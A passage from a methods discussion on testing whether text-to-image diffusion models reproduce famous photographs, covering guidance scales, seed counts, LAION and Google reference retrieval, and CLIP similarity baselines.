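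Ho and Salimans saw the same pattern. They trained models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and generated 50,000 images at each of many guidance strengths. They measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the set of generated images with real ones and rises when the generated images are poor or too uniform. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, it fell from 7.3 without guidance to 2.4 at a scale of 1.3, then rose to 21.5 at a scale of 5. Over the same range, a score that is higher when subjects are clearly recognisable rose from 82 to 421. Sample images of malamutes, a breed of sled dog, also became visibly less varied with guidance.

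These models used category labels instead of written prompts, so the exact values do not carry over to Stable Diffusion, though the direction of the effect probably does. Ho and Salimans also noticed that strongly guided images had saturated colours, which could make them less like a black-and-white photograph from 1936.

### What guidance does to copying

Guidance can also affect copying itself. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) traces the process step by step. At each step one can work out from the predicted noise what finished image the network currently expects. At the first step the input is pure noise. Without a prompt, the network's best guess is therefore close to μ, the average of all training images. With the prompt of a memorised image, its guess can already be close to that image, x*. Guidance combines the two guesses into roughly

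μ + s · (x* − μ)

At the usual scale of 7.5, the combined guess far overshoots the memorised image. If a value is 0.1 in the average image and 0.3 in the memorised one, the combined guess is 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.6.

The exaggerated guess then shapes the partly denoised image that the network receives at the next step. Both predictions are made from that image, so the prediction without the prompt also begins to move towards x*. If both equal x* by the last step, there is no overshoot, because x* + s · (x* − x*) = x* at any scale s.

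Kim and colleagues checked this account on 446 pairs of prompts and training images for Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating 20 images per prompt. Using SSCD, an encoder trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture, they found at least one close copy for 135 of the pairs. For these prompts, the first guess with the prompt was closer to the training image than it was for the other prompts, and the combined guess was closer to the predicted overshoot. They used only a guidance scale of 7.5, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often copies appear at other scales.

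If the first steps matter this much, delaying guidance should reduce copying. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* by starting with no guidance and switching it on partway through. In one example, switching it on at any point in roughly the first fifth of the process produced the memorised image, but switching it on one step after that produced a different picture. The change came at a different step when they used the same prompt with different starting noise.

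Across 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4, delaying guidance lowered the mean SSCD similarity from 0.55 to 0.30. But the 95th percentile fell only from 0.93 to 0.87, so some close copies remained. Researchers should record when guidance was active as well as its scale, since two runs at scale 7 can differ greatly if one leaves guidance off during the early steps.

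*An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the guidance scale directly, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images at every whole number from 0 to 7. At 0 the images were random. From 1 upwards, the images for heavily memorised examples became closer to the training images as the scale increased. At scale 1, some were only similar to the training images, but different starting noise gave perfect copies of the same ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that copying originates in the prediction made with the prompt, and that a higher scale can amplify otherwise weak memorisation. Images from an ordinary comparison group became sharper at higher scales but did not turn into copies.

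Ma and colleagues compared guidance scales on only a few examples, which they judged by eye. They also optimised the prompts numerically to reproduce each target image, so the prompts were not words that a person could type. A title such as "Afghan Girl" is a weaker cue, and the images it generates may respond differently to the guidance scale.

Copying can peak at a moderate guidance scale and decline as guidance increases further. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to generate three-dimensional objects from text and tried guidance scales of 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. They measured whether the generated shapes were closer to the training shapes than unseen real shapes were. Copying was low at scales 0 and 1, where the shapes were also poor, peaked at 3 and then declined. Models with 323 million and 1.5 billion parameters both showed this pattern.

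One prompt used by Pu and colleagues described a table lamp with a conical shade and a cylindrical base. At guidance scale 1, the nearest training shape was a vase. At 3, the model closely reproduced the training lamp that had this caption. At 5 and 7, it produced something closer to a slender cylinder, and at 10 the nearest training shape was a different lamp. The researchers suggest that very strong guidance makes the output reflect mainly part of the prompt, such as the base, and lose the rest of the object.

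The guidance scale of 3 should not be carried over to photographs. These models were small and trained on tens of thousands of objects, and a shape has no lighting, background or colour. In a matched test, Pu and colleagues also found stronger memorisation in a model trained on pictures of the objects than in one trained on the objects themselves. For heavily memorised photographs, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results are the better guide, and they show copies still getting closer to the originals at a scale of 7.

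The possibility of a peak may well transfer, especially when memorisation is weak. The two predictions might then never settle on the training image, and the overshoot would pull the output away from it. *Migrant Mother* could in principle be easier to reproduce at scale 3 than at 7. Van Noord and Garcia chose strong guidance to give the models the best chance of resembling the originals. The evidence on Stable Diffusion makes that choice reasonable, but they used only one scale per model, so they cannot rule out that a lower scale would reproduce the photographs more closely.

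### How many images to generate

A model may reproduce a photograph from some seeds but not others. Ma and colleagues tested 76 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to have memorised, running each optimised prompt with 100 different noise samples. Of these images, 61 appeared in all 100 samples, and the other 15 appeared in between 5 and 96.

If a fraction q of seeds gives a copy, the chance of seeing at least one copy among n images is

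1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of seeds give a copy, 10 images have a 40 per cent chance of including one, and 50 images have a 92 per cent chance. Fifty is therefore a sensible number for finding copies that are uncommon but not rare. If only 1 per cent of seeds give a copy, 50 images have about a 40 per cent chance of including one, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 300. If none of 50 images is a copy, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

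Rare copies are also easy to miss in an average. If 48 images have a similarity of 0.65 to the original and two have 0.95, the mean is 0.66. Researchers should keep the score of every image and look at the highest ones.

More images make the average more precise, but they cannot correct for a badly chosen prompt or guidance scale. Once a prompt has 50 images, another 50 at a different scale will often be more informative than 50 more at the same scale.

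### Choosing a model

Most of the evidence on copying still comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. For example, *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, with a smaller experiment on DeepFloyd IF, another early model. A practical reason is that earlier researchers had already found prompts that trigger memorised images in the two Stable Diffusion models, which gave Joo and colleagues 500 for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0. Researchers testing a newer model would first have to find such prompts, which is much harder when the training data is secret.

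It is hard to predict whether newer models copy more or less than older ones. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying, and Ma and colleagues found no copies in Stable Diffusion 2.1, only very similar images. However, they had looked for images that version 1.4 had memorised or that were heavily duplicated in its training data, so they could have missed others that the newer model had learned. Increasing model size has the opposite effect to removing duplicates. In Pu and colleagues' experiments with 3D shapes, larger models memorised more, while larger training sets reduced memorisation.

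Captions may matter too. Pu and colleagues' 3D shape models copied more when trained on whole paragraphs than on short phrases. Developers of recent image models often add long machine-written descriptions to the captions from the web, which could strengthen the link between a photograph and a detailed description of it, and weaken the link to its title. If so, a newer model might fail to reproduce "Migrant Mother" from its title but succeed from a description of the woman's pose and the two children, though results from 3D shapes alone can't establish this.

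Two common training methods can make a model's images more alike even at a low guidance scale. The first is *distillation*, in which developers train a fast model to imitate a slower one. A standard diffusion model may need 20 to 50 steps per image, while a distilled one needs perhaps one to four. The fast model often learns from images that the slow one produced with strong guidance, so it learns their reduced variety too. It may also lose some of the less common images the slow model could produce, because the training rewards making a convincing image from each seed more than covering the full range of possible images.

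Some distilled models ignore the guidance scale. Others were trained to take it as an input, so setting it to 1 does not necessarily give the same result as using s = 1 in the formula. Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes in standard and distilled variants. Van Noord and Garcia do not specify in their main text which variant they used, but 20 steps and a scale of 7 suggest a standard one.

The second method is *preference tuning*, in which developers ask people which of several images they like better and adjust the model to produce more images like the ones they chose. People tend to judge images singly or in pairs, so the tuning does little to reward variety across 50 seeds. If they prefer dramatic light and a centred subject, the tuned model may produce these for almost any prompt. Its images of a farm worker would then closely resemble each other, and could also look less like Lange's photograph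 than the untuned model's images do.

How much variety a model loses depends on its teacher, its training and the preferences its developers collected. To test whether either method explains a result, a researcher can run the same prompts through the tuned or distilled model and the version it came from. If the earlier version isn't available, control prompts at least give a baseline for how varied the model's images normally are.

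### A procedure for generating the images

For each model, the researcher can then proceed as follows:

1. Choose the exact model version and record the number of steps, the image size, the method of removing noise and any negative prompt. The simplest choice is to use no negative prompt at all.
2. Fix a list of 50 seeds and use it for every photograph, prompt and guidance scale. Kim and colleagues reused the same 20 seeds for all their prompts in this way.
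3. Generate images at scales 1, 3, 5 and 7, with guidance active at every step. If the model does not allow this, use the settings it offers and report that its scale has a different meaning.
4. Run the control prompts for ordinary photographs at every one of these scales, with the same seeds.
5. Keep all the images, including failures, and report the results for each scale separately.

Jain and colleagues found that the starting noise affects whether an image turns into a copy. If each guidance scale uses the same seeds, a difference between scales 3 and 7 cannot come from different starting noise. This works only within one model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5, for example, use noise arrays of different sizes, so the same seed gives them different starting noise.

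To separate guidance's effect on all prompts from its effect on the famous photograph, the researcher uses the controls to compute the difference D, defined in the previous section, at each scale. If the scores of the famous and the ordinary photographs rise by the same amount between scales 1 and 7, D stays constant, and the scores probably rose because all the images follow their prompts more closely. If D grows, guidance may be amplifying a memorised image, and the researcher should inspect the closest matches. A close copy at scale 1 is particularly informative because the software has not exaggerated the prompt's effect. A low score there is less informative, since images at scale 1 are often poor and follow the prompt only loosely.

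Three prompts for the famous photograph and three control prompts, each run at four guidance scales with 50 seeds per scale, produce 1,200 images per photograph. For all 26 photographs, that is 31,200 images per model, eight times as many as van Noord and Garcia generated with each of their models. A researcher without enough compute for this could run scales 1 and 7 for every photograph and the other two scales for a random subset of photographs, selected before seeing any results.

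## Collecting reference images and detecting failed retrieval

CLIP gives fairly high similarity scores to many pairs of images that merely share a subject, so the scores of generated images need a baseline. Van Noord and Garcia used real images for this. In March 2025 they entered each photograph's name, template and description into two search tools, Google Image Search and Have I Been Trained. They aimed for 50 images per query from each tool, or 7,800 in total, the same number they had generated. They collected fewer because some queries to Have I Been Trained returned nothing, and these empty results badly distorted one set of scores.

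### What each collection stands for

Researchers compare the generated images with the original photograph, so they need to choose its file carefully. Korda's full frame of Che Guevara includes another man's profile and some palm leaves, which the famous version crops out. Several photographers besides Widener photographed the man in front of the tanks. If more than one version is well known, researchers can compare the generated images with each of them, but should then treat the control photographs the same way.

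The images from Google show what the web, as Google ranks it, associates with a phrase. Their average similarity to the original was 0.762 for names, 0.794 for templates and 0.754 for descriptions. Van Noord and Garcia report that the results contained many copies of the photographs, along with related photographs, book covers and pictures of the photographers. Because a search engine can return existing copies, a text-to-image model that makes new pictures has not necessarily failed if it scores lower.

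Google's results are most useful for checking whether a prompt is ambiguous. "Situation Room", for example, is also the name of a CNN programme. If a search for the phrase mostly returned results about the programme, a model's failure to produce Pete Souza's photograph from that title would be weak evidence that the model hadn't retained it. But the results don't show what a model was trained on, because a search in 2025 can return pages newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, including AI-generated imitations of the photograph.

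Have I Been Trained comes closer to the training data. Spawning built it so that artists could look for their work in public training collections, and van Noord and Garcia used it to search LAION-5B. But fifty results may be a small fraction of the relevant images a model could have been trained on, and developers filter the collection again before training.

LAION-5B also contains only some of the images on the web. Its makers used CLIP to compare each image with its alt text (the description a web page attaches to a picture) and discarded about 90 per cent of the pairs as poor matches, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). They would probably have discarded a copy of Rosenthal's photograph that had only a file name as its alt text.

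### When an empty result counts as zero

The images from Have I Been Trained had an average similarity to the original of 0.670 for names, 0.538 for templates and 0.165 for descriptions. Van Noord and Garcia explain that the tool returned no results for a number of descriptions, and that they counted each of these queries as a similarity of 0. The low average for descriptions therefore does not by itself show that LAION-5B contains hardly anything that resembles the photographs.

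They don't report how many queries failed. A rough estimate is possible, because with zeros included, the average over the 26 photographs is

reported average = (answered queries / 26) × average over answered queries

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every name query returned images and that answered queries scored 0.670 on average under all three wordings. For templates, the number answered would be 26 × 0.538 / 0.670, or about 21. For descriptions it would be 26 × 0.165 / 0.670, or about 6. The same calculation works for in-group similarity, the average similarity between the images that one query returned:

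| Wording | Similarity to the original | Implied queries answered | In-group similarity | Implied queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.670 | 26 (assumed) | 0.65 | 26 (assumed) |
| Template | 0.538 | 20.9 | 0.52 | 20.8 |
| Description | 0.165 | 6.4 | 0.17 | 6.8 |

The two measures imply nearly the same numbers, which is expected if the same empty queries added zeros to both averages. If the description queries had returned irrelevant photographs instead, the in-group similarity is unlikely to have fallen as low as 0.17, because CLIP usually gives even two unrelated photographs a clearly higher score.

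The estimate for descriptions doesn't depend heavily on the assumed 0.670. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so at least five queries must have returned images. If the successful queries averaged only 0.5, there would have been eight or nine of them. In each case, Have I Been Trained returned no images for most of the descriptions.

An empty result, like a refused prompt, leaves no embedding to compare, so researchers should record it as missing rather than as a dissimilar image. They should first report how many of the 26 queries returned images and how many images each returned, then give the average similarity for the queries that returned images. With the illustrative figures, the result for descriptions would be "6 or 7 of 26 queries returned images, average similarity 0.67", which suggests a problem with the search tool rather than the training data.

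Averages over answered queries can still mislead, because the answered queries are not a random sample. The description of Korda's portrait has four words, two of which are "Che Guevara", while the description of Lee Miller's photograph of survivors at Buchenwald has 23 words and is likely to match few captions. Suppose only six descriptions returned results, with an average of 0.80, and the names of the same six photographs averaged 0.82. Comparing 0.80 with the 0.67 average for all 26 names would make descriptions look better, although they work slightly worse for these six photographs. A fair comparison uses only the photographs for which every wording returned images.

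Van Noord and Garcia recognise that the retrieval failed, and they don't treat the low scores as a finding about LAION-5B. They do conclude from the name queries that the collection holds many images similar to the photographs, and that the models' weak reproduction therefore points to an effect of training. They checked separately that all 26 photographs are in LAION-5B, which supports the first conclusion. The name queries' score of 0.670 adds little support, because the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from the same names scored 0.652. Counting the actual copies among the search results would give better evidence.

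### Searching captions and searching embeddings

Why a query fails depends on how the tool searches. A *caption search* looks for the query's words in the text that accompanies each image. It is fast and suits counting, but it misses copies whose captions use other words or another language. For example, a search for "Raising the flag on Iwo Jima" would miss a copy with a Japanese caption. Of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion captions, 2.32 billion are in English, 2.26 billion are in other languages, and 1.27 billion have no identified language.

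A caption search also finds images that don't show what the caption mentions. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, searched LAION captions for the names of people and artists. On average, only 60 per cent of the matching images showed the person or the artist's style.

An *embedding search* converts a text or image query into an embedding and finds the images with the closest embeddings. It can find a copy of a photograph regardless of the caption. It also always returns something, because some image is always the closest, even if it is unsuitable. An empty result therefore suggests that the tool searched captions instead, filtered out the results or had a technical fault. Van Noord and Garcia suspect that Have I Been Trained matched their prompts to captions and was sensitive to exact keywords. The tool originally relied on CLIP embeddings, so its method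 may have changed by 2025.

Embedding searches of billions of images are usually approximate. At 512 numbers per image and two bytes per number, the embeddings for LAION-5B would take up about 6 terabytes. To avoid comparing the query with all of them, the software sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance, searches only the few clusters nearest to the query, and often stores compressed embeddings. The search can therefore miss a copy in a neighbouring cluster. One can estimate how often this happens by searching for a few hundred images known to be in the index and counting how many the software finds.

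Filters also cause missing results. The Wolfram Function Repository has a function for querying LAION's search service. By default, it removes duplicates, violent images and images classed as unsafe, and it favours images with a high aesthetic score. These settings could hide Eddie Adams's photograph of an execution in Saigon even if the collection held hundreds of copies.

A few simple checks can distinguish these failures from a photograph's real absence:

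- Run a query that must succeed, such as "dog", immediately before and after the others.
- Record an error message separately from an empty list, and repeat the query on another day.
- Switch off the filters where possible, and record those that remain.
- Search with the photograph itself as well as with words.

The last check is the most informative. Have I Been Trained has also accepted uploaded images, as Fernández describes in *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out*. If uploading Rosenthal's photograph finds copies but searching by its description finds nothing, the photograph is in the collection and the caption search has failed.

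### Duplicates, crops and dead links

Once a search succeeds, the researcher has to decide what to do with repeated images. LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicates, about 12 per cent of the total, and some images are repeated far more often than others. In the subset of LAION that Somepalli and colleagues examined, a randomly chosen image appeared 11.6 times on average, compared with 34.1 times for training images that Stable Diffusion had closely reproduced.

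Duplicates strongly affect the average similarity of a reference collection. If exact copies score 1 and all other results score 0.6, a collection in which 40 per cent of the images are copies averages 0.76. A collection with no copies has the same average if every image scores 0.76. Researchers should therefore count the copies separately. They should keep duplicates when estimating how often a model could have seen a photograph, and remove them when measuring what else the web or the training data associates with a phrase.

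De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic separated near-duplicates of a work from images that are only related to it. For each cultural reference, they searched LAION-400M for images with the title in the caption and a CLIP similarity to the original above 0.7. They then removed near-duplicates using SSCD, an encoder for recognising altered copies, leaving related material such as merchandise and derivative pictures. For Rosenthal's photograph, this material might include images of the bronze memorial, the postage stamp and parodies.

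For films and series, which have no single original, the reference set was instead the top 50 Google images for each title, excluding those whose average CLIP similarity to the others was below 0.7. This filter discards stray results, but it relies on most of the results being relevant. If a search for "Tank Man" returned mainly soldiers in tanks, the filter could remove Jeff Widener's photograph and keep the soldiers. For a famous photograph, it is safer to compare each result with the original.

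Crops and composites are harder to find. An embedding describes the whole image, so a book cover with a small print of *Migrant Mother* may be closer to other book covers than to the photograph. Searching with common crops as well as the full photograph finds more of them but still misses some.

LAION's collections are lists of web addresses with the accompanying text, and contain no images. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that it discarded the images after computing their embeddings, so anyone who wants them must download them from the original sites. Verma and colleagues could still retrieve 74 per cent of the images they looked for. If that rate and their figure of 60 per cent applied independently, 100 captions naming a person would yield about 44 usable pictures of that person.

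Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that a working link may also lead to a different image than it did when LAION recorded it. The losses are unlikely to be random. Links to famous press photographs may break more often than others, because news sites reorganise their archives and agencies have copies of valuable photographs taken down.

Verma and colleagues' procedure allows for both irrelevant captions and dead links. For each person or artist, they took up to 100,000 images whose captions contained the name and compared them with up to ten reference images, which they had collected from a search engine and checked by hand. When more than 100,000 captions contained the name, they multiplied the share of matching images by the total number of captions. For example, if 300,000 captions mentioned Iwo Jima and 5 per cent of the images checked showed Rosenthal's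 photograph, the estimate would be 15,000 copies.

The estimate assumes that captions mention the search term, so it misses copies whose captions don't. Verma and colleagues found that this assumption held for people and artists. It is less safe for photographs, because a newspaper caption may describe the event without giving the picture's title.

### How much of the training data a search covers

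Even a well-designed search can find only images in the data it covers. Somepalli and colleagues searched 12 million images, less than 0.6 per cent of the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, but the search missed it because the picture was among the 600 million images used in the last stage of training and not among the 12 million searched. A researcher who relied on the search alone would have classed the output as new.

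Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 images from captions in the subset, and about 170, or 1.88 per cent, closely resembled an image in it. None of the generated images matched the image whose caption had served as the prompt, so checking only that image would have found no copies. They rightly treat this overall figure as an underestimate.

One copy of a famous photograph is enough for retrieval, but this subset may contain none because it consists of the images that software rated as most attractive. A grainy press photograph is unlikely to be selected, and all its copies are likely to receive similar ratings. A random subset containing 0.6 per cent of the data would include at least one of m copies with probability 1 − 0.994ᵐ, which is 45 per cent for 100 copies and 95 per cent for 500. Researchers should therefore report how a subset was chosen as well as its size.

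### Access to LAION today

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024, LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions (LAION, 2024). The stricter of its two editions also removes most sexual content. Researchers can download either edition from Hugging Face after giving their affiliation and agreeing to conditions.

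Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, so any photograph found in it was also in the original LAION-5B, but a photograph in the original may be missing from the revised release. LAION reports that its filters removed 65 million entries from one edition and 176 million from the other, but these removals don't account for the whole difference from the original 5.85 billion. An automated filter could mistakenly remove Nick Ut's *Accidental Napalm* because it shows a naked child, so its absence from Re-LAION-5B would not show that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had never trained on it.

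The public search tools have fared worse. In *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, Willison describes a caption search he built for the same 12 million images that Somepalli and colleagues used, but it has been offline since December 2023. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the website for searching LAION-5B by CLIP embedding is no longer accessible, though its code is available to run locally. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile of Spawning's services, lists a September 2025 update to Have I Been Trained but describes the public site as under maintenance. Researchers may therefore be unable to repeat the searches of March 2025.

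The most practical method now is to download the Re-LAION-5B list, search its captions locally in several languages, download the matching images and compare their embeddings with that of the original photograph. This requires embeddings only for the candidates, whereas searching the whole collection by image requires an index of all the embeddings. LAION released such an index in January 2023 but later took down LAION-5B and its known derivatives, so a researcher may have to build a new one. Researchers should save the result lists, the dates and the images, because others may not be able to retrieve them later.

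### Models with undisclosed training data

Many models, including Google's Imagen 4, have training data that is not public. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic could still test Imagen 4 by comparing its images with the reference images. This comparison can show that an output closely matches *Afghan Girl*, but not how often the photograph appeared in the training data.

A public collection can serve as a rough substitute for a model's training data. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic used LAION-400M this way for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and call the resulting findings indicative. The approach is reasonable because large collections often draw on the same sources. LAION-5B, for example, overlaps substantially with CommonPool, another public collection taken from the same web archive. A photograph with a thousand copies in LAION-5B very probably appears in another developer's web data too. But a photograph missing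 from LAION-5B may still be in that developer's training data, licensed from a picture agency.

A web search restricted to pages published before the model's training cutoff can add evidence that the photograph was available, and it excludes most AI-generated imitations. It cannot show how many copies remained after the developer removed duplicates, or which captions were paired with them.

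## Computing similarity to the photograph and similarity within the group

The researcher turns each image file into an embedding and computes two scores for each group. *Icon similarity* is the average cosine similarity between the photograph and the images in the group. *In-group similarity* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of images within the group. Both are simple to compute but harder to interpret, because a group's spread limits how high its icon similarity can be, and because the CLIP embeddings of even unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity well above zero.

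### From image files to cosines

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's public code for the encoder, contains the necessary functions. The calculation has five steps:

1. Resize and crop every image to the format the encoder expects.
2. Run the encoder on each image to get its embedding.
3. Divide each embedding by its length, so that the result has length 1.
4. Multiply the matching numbers of two such vectors and add up the products. This is their dot product, which for vectors of length 1 equals their cosine similarity.
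5. Average the cosines.

The first step can discard part of the photograph. OpenAI's standard settings, which patrickjohncyh reproduces in *fashion-clip / preprocessor_config.json*, shrink the image to 224 pixels along its shorter side, keep the central square and adjust the colour values. A landscape photograph with sides in the ratio 3:2 becomes 336 by 224 pixels and then loses 56 pixels at each end, a third of its width. Stable Diffusion 1.4 normally produces square images, which aren't cropped, so the similarity score compares the middle of the photograph with the whole generated image. If an important figure stands near the edge, the researcher can add plain borders to make the photograph square, although the borders will also affect the embedding.

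Similarity scores also depend on the version of the encoder. Van Noord and Garcia state only that they used a pre-trained CLIP image encoder, so their scores are hard to compare with those from a named version, such as ViT-B/32.

The third step scales the embeddings so that every image counts equally. Figures in Levi and Gilboa (2025), *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, imply that ViT-B/32 embeddings of ordinary photographs have a length of about 10.7 before scaling. Length does not affect the cosine between two images, but longer embeddings would have more influence on an average of unscaled embeddings.

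### The two averages

Let p be the photograph's embedding and g₁, …, g_N the embeddings of the N images in a group, all of length 1. Icon similarity S and in-group similarity T are

S = (1/N) · Σⱼ cos(p, gⱼ)

T = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ₖ cos(gⱼ, gₖ)

For 50 images, T is the average similarity across all 1,225 pairs of different images. It leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Stanford NLP's *group average agglomerative clustering*, a textbook page on sorting documents into groups, explains that self-similarities make up a larger share of the comparisons in a small group and would raise its score unfairly. If T is 0.88, including them would raise it to 0.92 for three images but only to 0.882 for 50.

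*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023), a study of training data, used the same kind of CLIP average as *in-group similarity* to measure how varied the images in a category are. Lower values mean more variety. In almost two-thirds of the categories, images selected from LAION were significantly more varied than those in ImageNet.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two-dimensional arrows can show how the scores behave. Suppose three generated images point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees and the photograph points at 60. Their cosines with the photograph are 0.50, 0.77 and 0.94, and the average, 0.735, is the icon similarity. The pairs of images are 20, 20 and 40 degrees apart, and their cosines average 0.88, which is the in-group similarity. On average, the images resemble each other more than they resemble the photograph.

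Now suppose the images point at −30, 0 and 30 degrees and the photograph at 0. In-group similarity falls to 0.74 because the images are more spread out than in the first group. Icon similarity rises to 0.91 because they are centered on the photograph instead of all lying to one side of it.

### How the scores are linked

The link between the two scores is the group's centre, m, which is the average of its embeddings:

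m = (1/N) · Σⱼ gⱼ

The dot product of p with this average equals the average of its dot products with the individual images, and that is S. Since p has length 1, dividing S by the length of m gives the cosine between the photograph and the centre:

cos(p, m) = S / |m|

The length of m depends on how scattered the images are. If they all point the same way, it is 1. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel out and m is shorter. Multiplying m by itself produces N² dot products, divided by N². Of these, N are an image's product with itself, which is 1, and the other N(N − 1) have an average of T. Therefore

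|m|² = [N + N(N − 1) · T] / N² = [1 + (N − 1) · T] / N

For the group at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, |m|² is (1 + 2 × 0.882) / 3, or 0.921, so |m| is 0.96. Dividing 0.735 by 0.96 gives 0.766, which is the cosine of the 40-degree angle between the group's centre, at 20 degrees, and the photograph, at 60. For the looser group, |m| is 0.91, the same as its icon similarity, so the cosine is 1 and the centre points in exactly the same direction as the photograph.

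A cosine cannot exceed 1, so icon similarity cannot exceed |m|. A more scattered group therefore has a lower maximum icon similarity, even when its centre matches the photograph perfectly. For 50 images, the maximum is 0.94 if in-group similarity is 0.88, and 0.83 if it is 0.69.

### The scores of generated images and Google results

The table gives van Noord and Garcia's averages over the 26 photographs for both Stable Diffusion models and Google Image Search. It omits their LAION-5B results because the failed queries distorted them. The last column gives the result of applying the formula for cos(p, m) to these averages, with 50 images per group.

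| Source | Wording | Icon similarity | In-group similarity | Photograph to centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Name | 0.643 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Template | 0.692 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Description | 0.745 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Name | 0.652 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Template | 0.678 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Description | 0.735 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
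| Google | Name | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Google | Template | 0.794 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Google | Description | 0.754 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

With descriptions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Google have nearly the same icon similarity, 0.735 and 0.754. Van Noord and Garcia infer from this that the generated images are "highly similar to the iconic images", but the in-group scores make that doubtful. The Google results are much more scattered, which lowers the maximum icon similarity they could have, and they come closer to that maximum. Their centre has a cosine of about 0.90 with the photograph, an angle of 25 degrees, compared with about 0.78, or 39 degrees, for the generated images. The generated images form a tight cluster some distance from the photograph, like the first group of arrows.

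The Google results include many copies of the photographs, which probably explains part of the difference between the centres. Van Noord and Garcia conclude overall that the models do not represent most of these photographs strongly, and this fits the scores better than the description "highly similar" does.

When the prompt is the photograph's name, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has slightly higher icon similarity than the other model, but the last column shows that the centre of its images is slightly further from the photograph. Its images are more alike, which makes |m| larger, and a larger |m| raises icon similarity even if the centre's direction stays the same.

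These cosines with the centre are only illustrative, because the formula applies to one photograph at a time and the study gives averages over 26 photographs. Suppose two photographs had icon similarities of 0.95 and 0.52, and in-group similarities of 0.95 and 0.81. Their averages would match those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with descriptions. The two photographs' cosines with the centre would be 0.97 and 0.58, so the average of 0.78 would be far from both.

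The study's survey of viewers suggests that the photographs differ widely. With descriptions, the share of viewers who recognised the picture behind a generated image ranges from zero for several photographs to 83 per cent for *V-J Day in Times Square*.

### Why zero is not the baseline

Whether a score of 0.735 is high depends on what unrelated images score. If embeddings were spread evenly across all directions, two unrelated ones would have a cosine near 0. As *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains for text embeddings, the typical deviation from 0 would be about 1/√d for embeddings of d numbers, or 0.04 for d = 512. But trained encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated items have a clearly positive cosine.

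*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this cone effect on 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned images. With CLIP's Vision Transformer, the average cosine similarity over all pairs was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. With ResNet-18, an older type of network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, the average was 0.56 and the lowest 0.23.

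The cone appears even without training, since a ResNet with random weights gave an average cosine of 0.99. Liang and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the nonlinear functions between a network's layers, and random networks without them showed little of it. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, replaces every negative number with zero. Two vectors without negative numbers can't point in opposite directions, so their cosine is at least 0. Liang and colleagues proved that a random layer followed by ReLU very probably increases the cosine of two vectors unless they are already close, so the cone tends to narrow with each layer.

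The baseline also depends on what the images show. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measured the length of the mean embedding for several image collections. For a large collection, the square of this length is almost exactly the average pair cosine, by the formula for |m|². The table shows both values for CLIP ViT-B/32.

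| Images | Length of the mean embedding | Average pair cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from a collection of true and fake news posts | 0.654 | 0.43 |
| Everyday scenes from MSCOCO | 0.691 | 0.48 |
| Food | 0.810 | 0.66 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.862 | 0.74 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.970 | 0.94 |

Two indoor scenes chosen at random therefore score about 0.74, the same as Stable Diffusion 3.5's images score against the famous photographs when the prompts include descriptions. If van Noord and Garcia used ViT-B/32, a score of 0.74 for *Situation Room*, which shows people around a table indoors, could reflect only the type of scene. For a picture of a flag on a hilltop, the same score might be well above the baseline. SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google, shows the same pattern, with 0.49 for everyday scenes and 0.71 for indoor ones.

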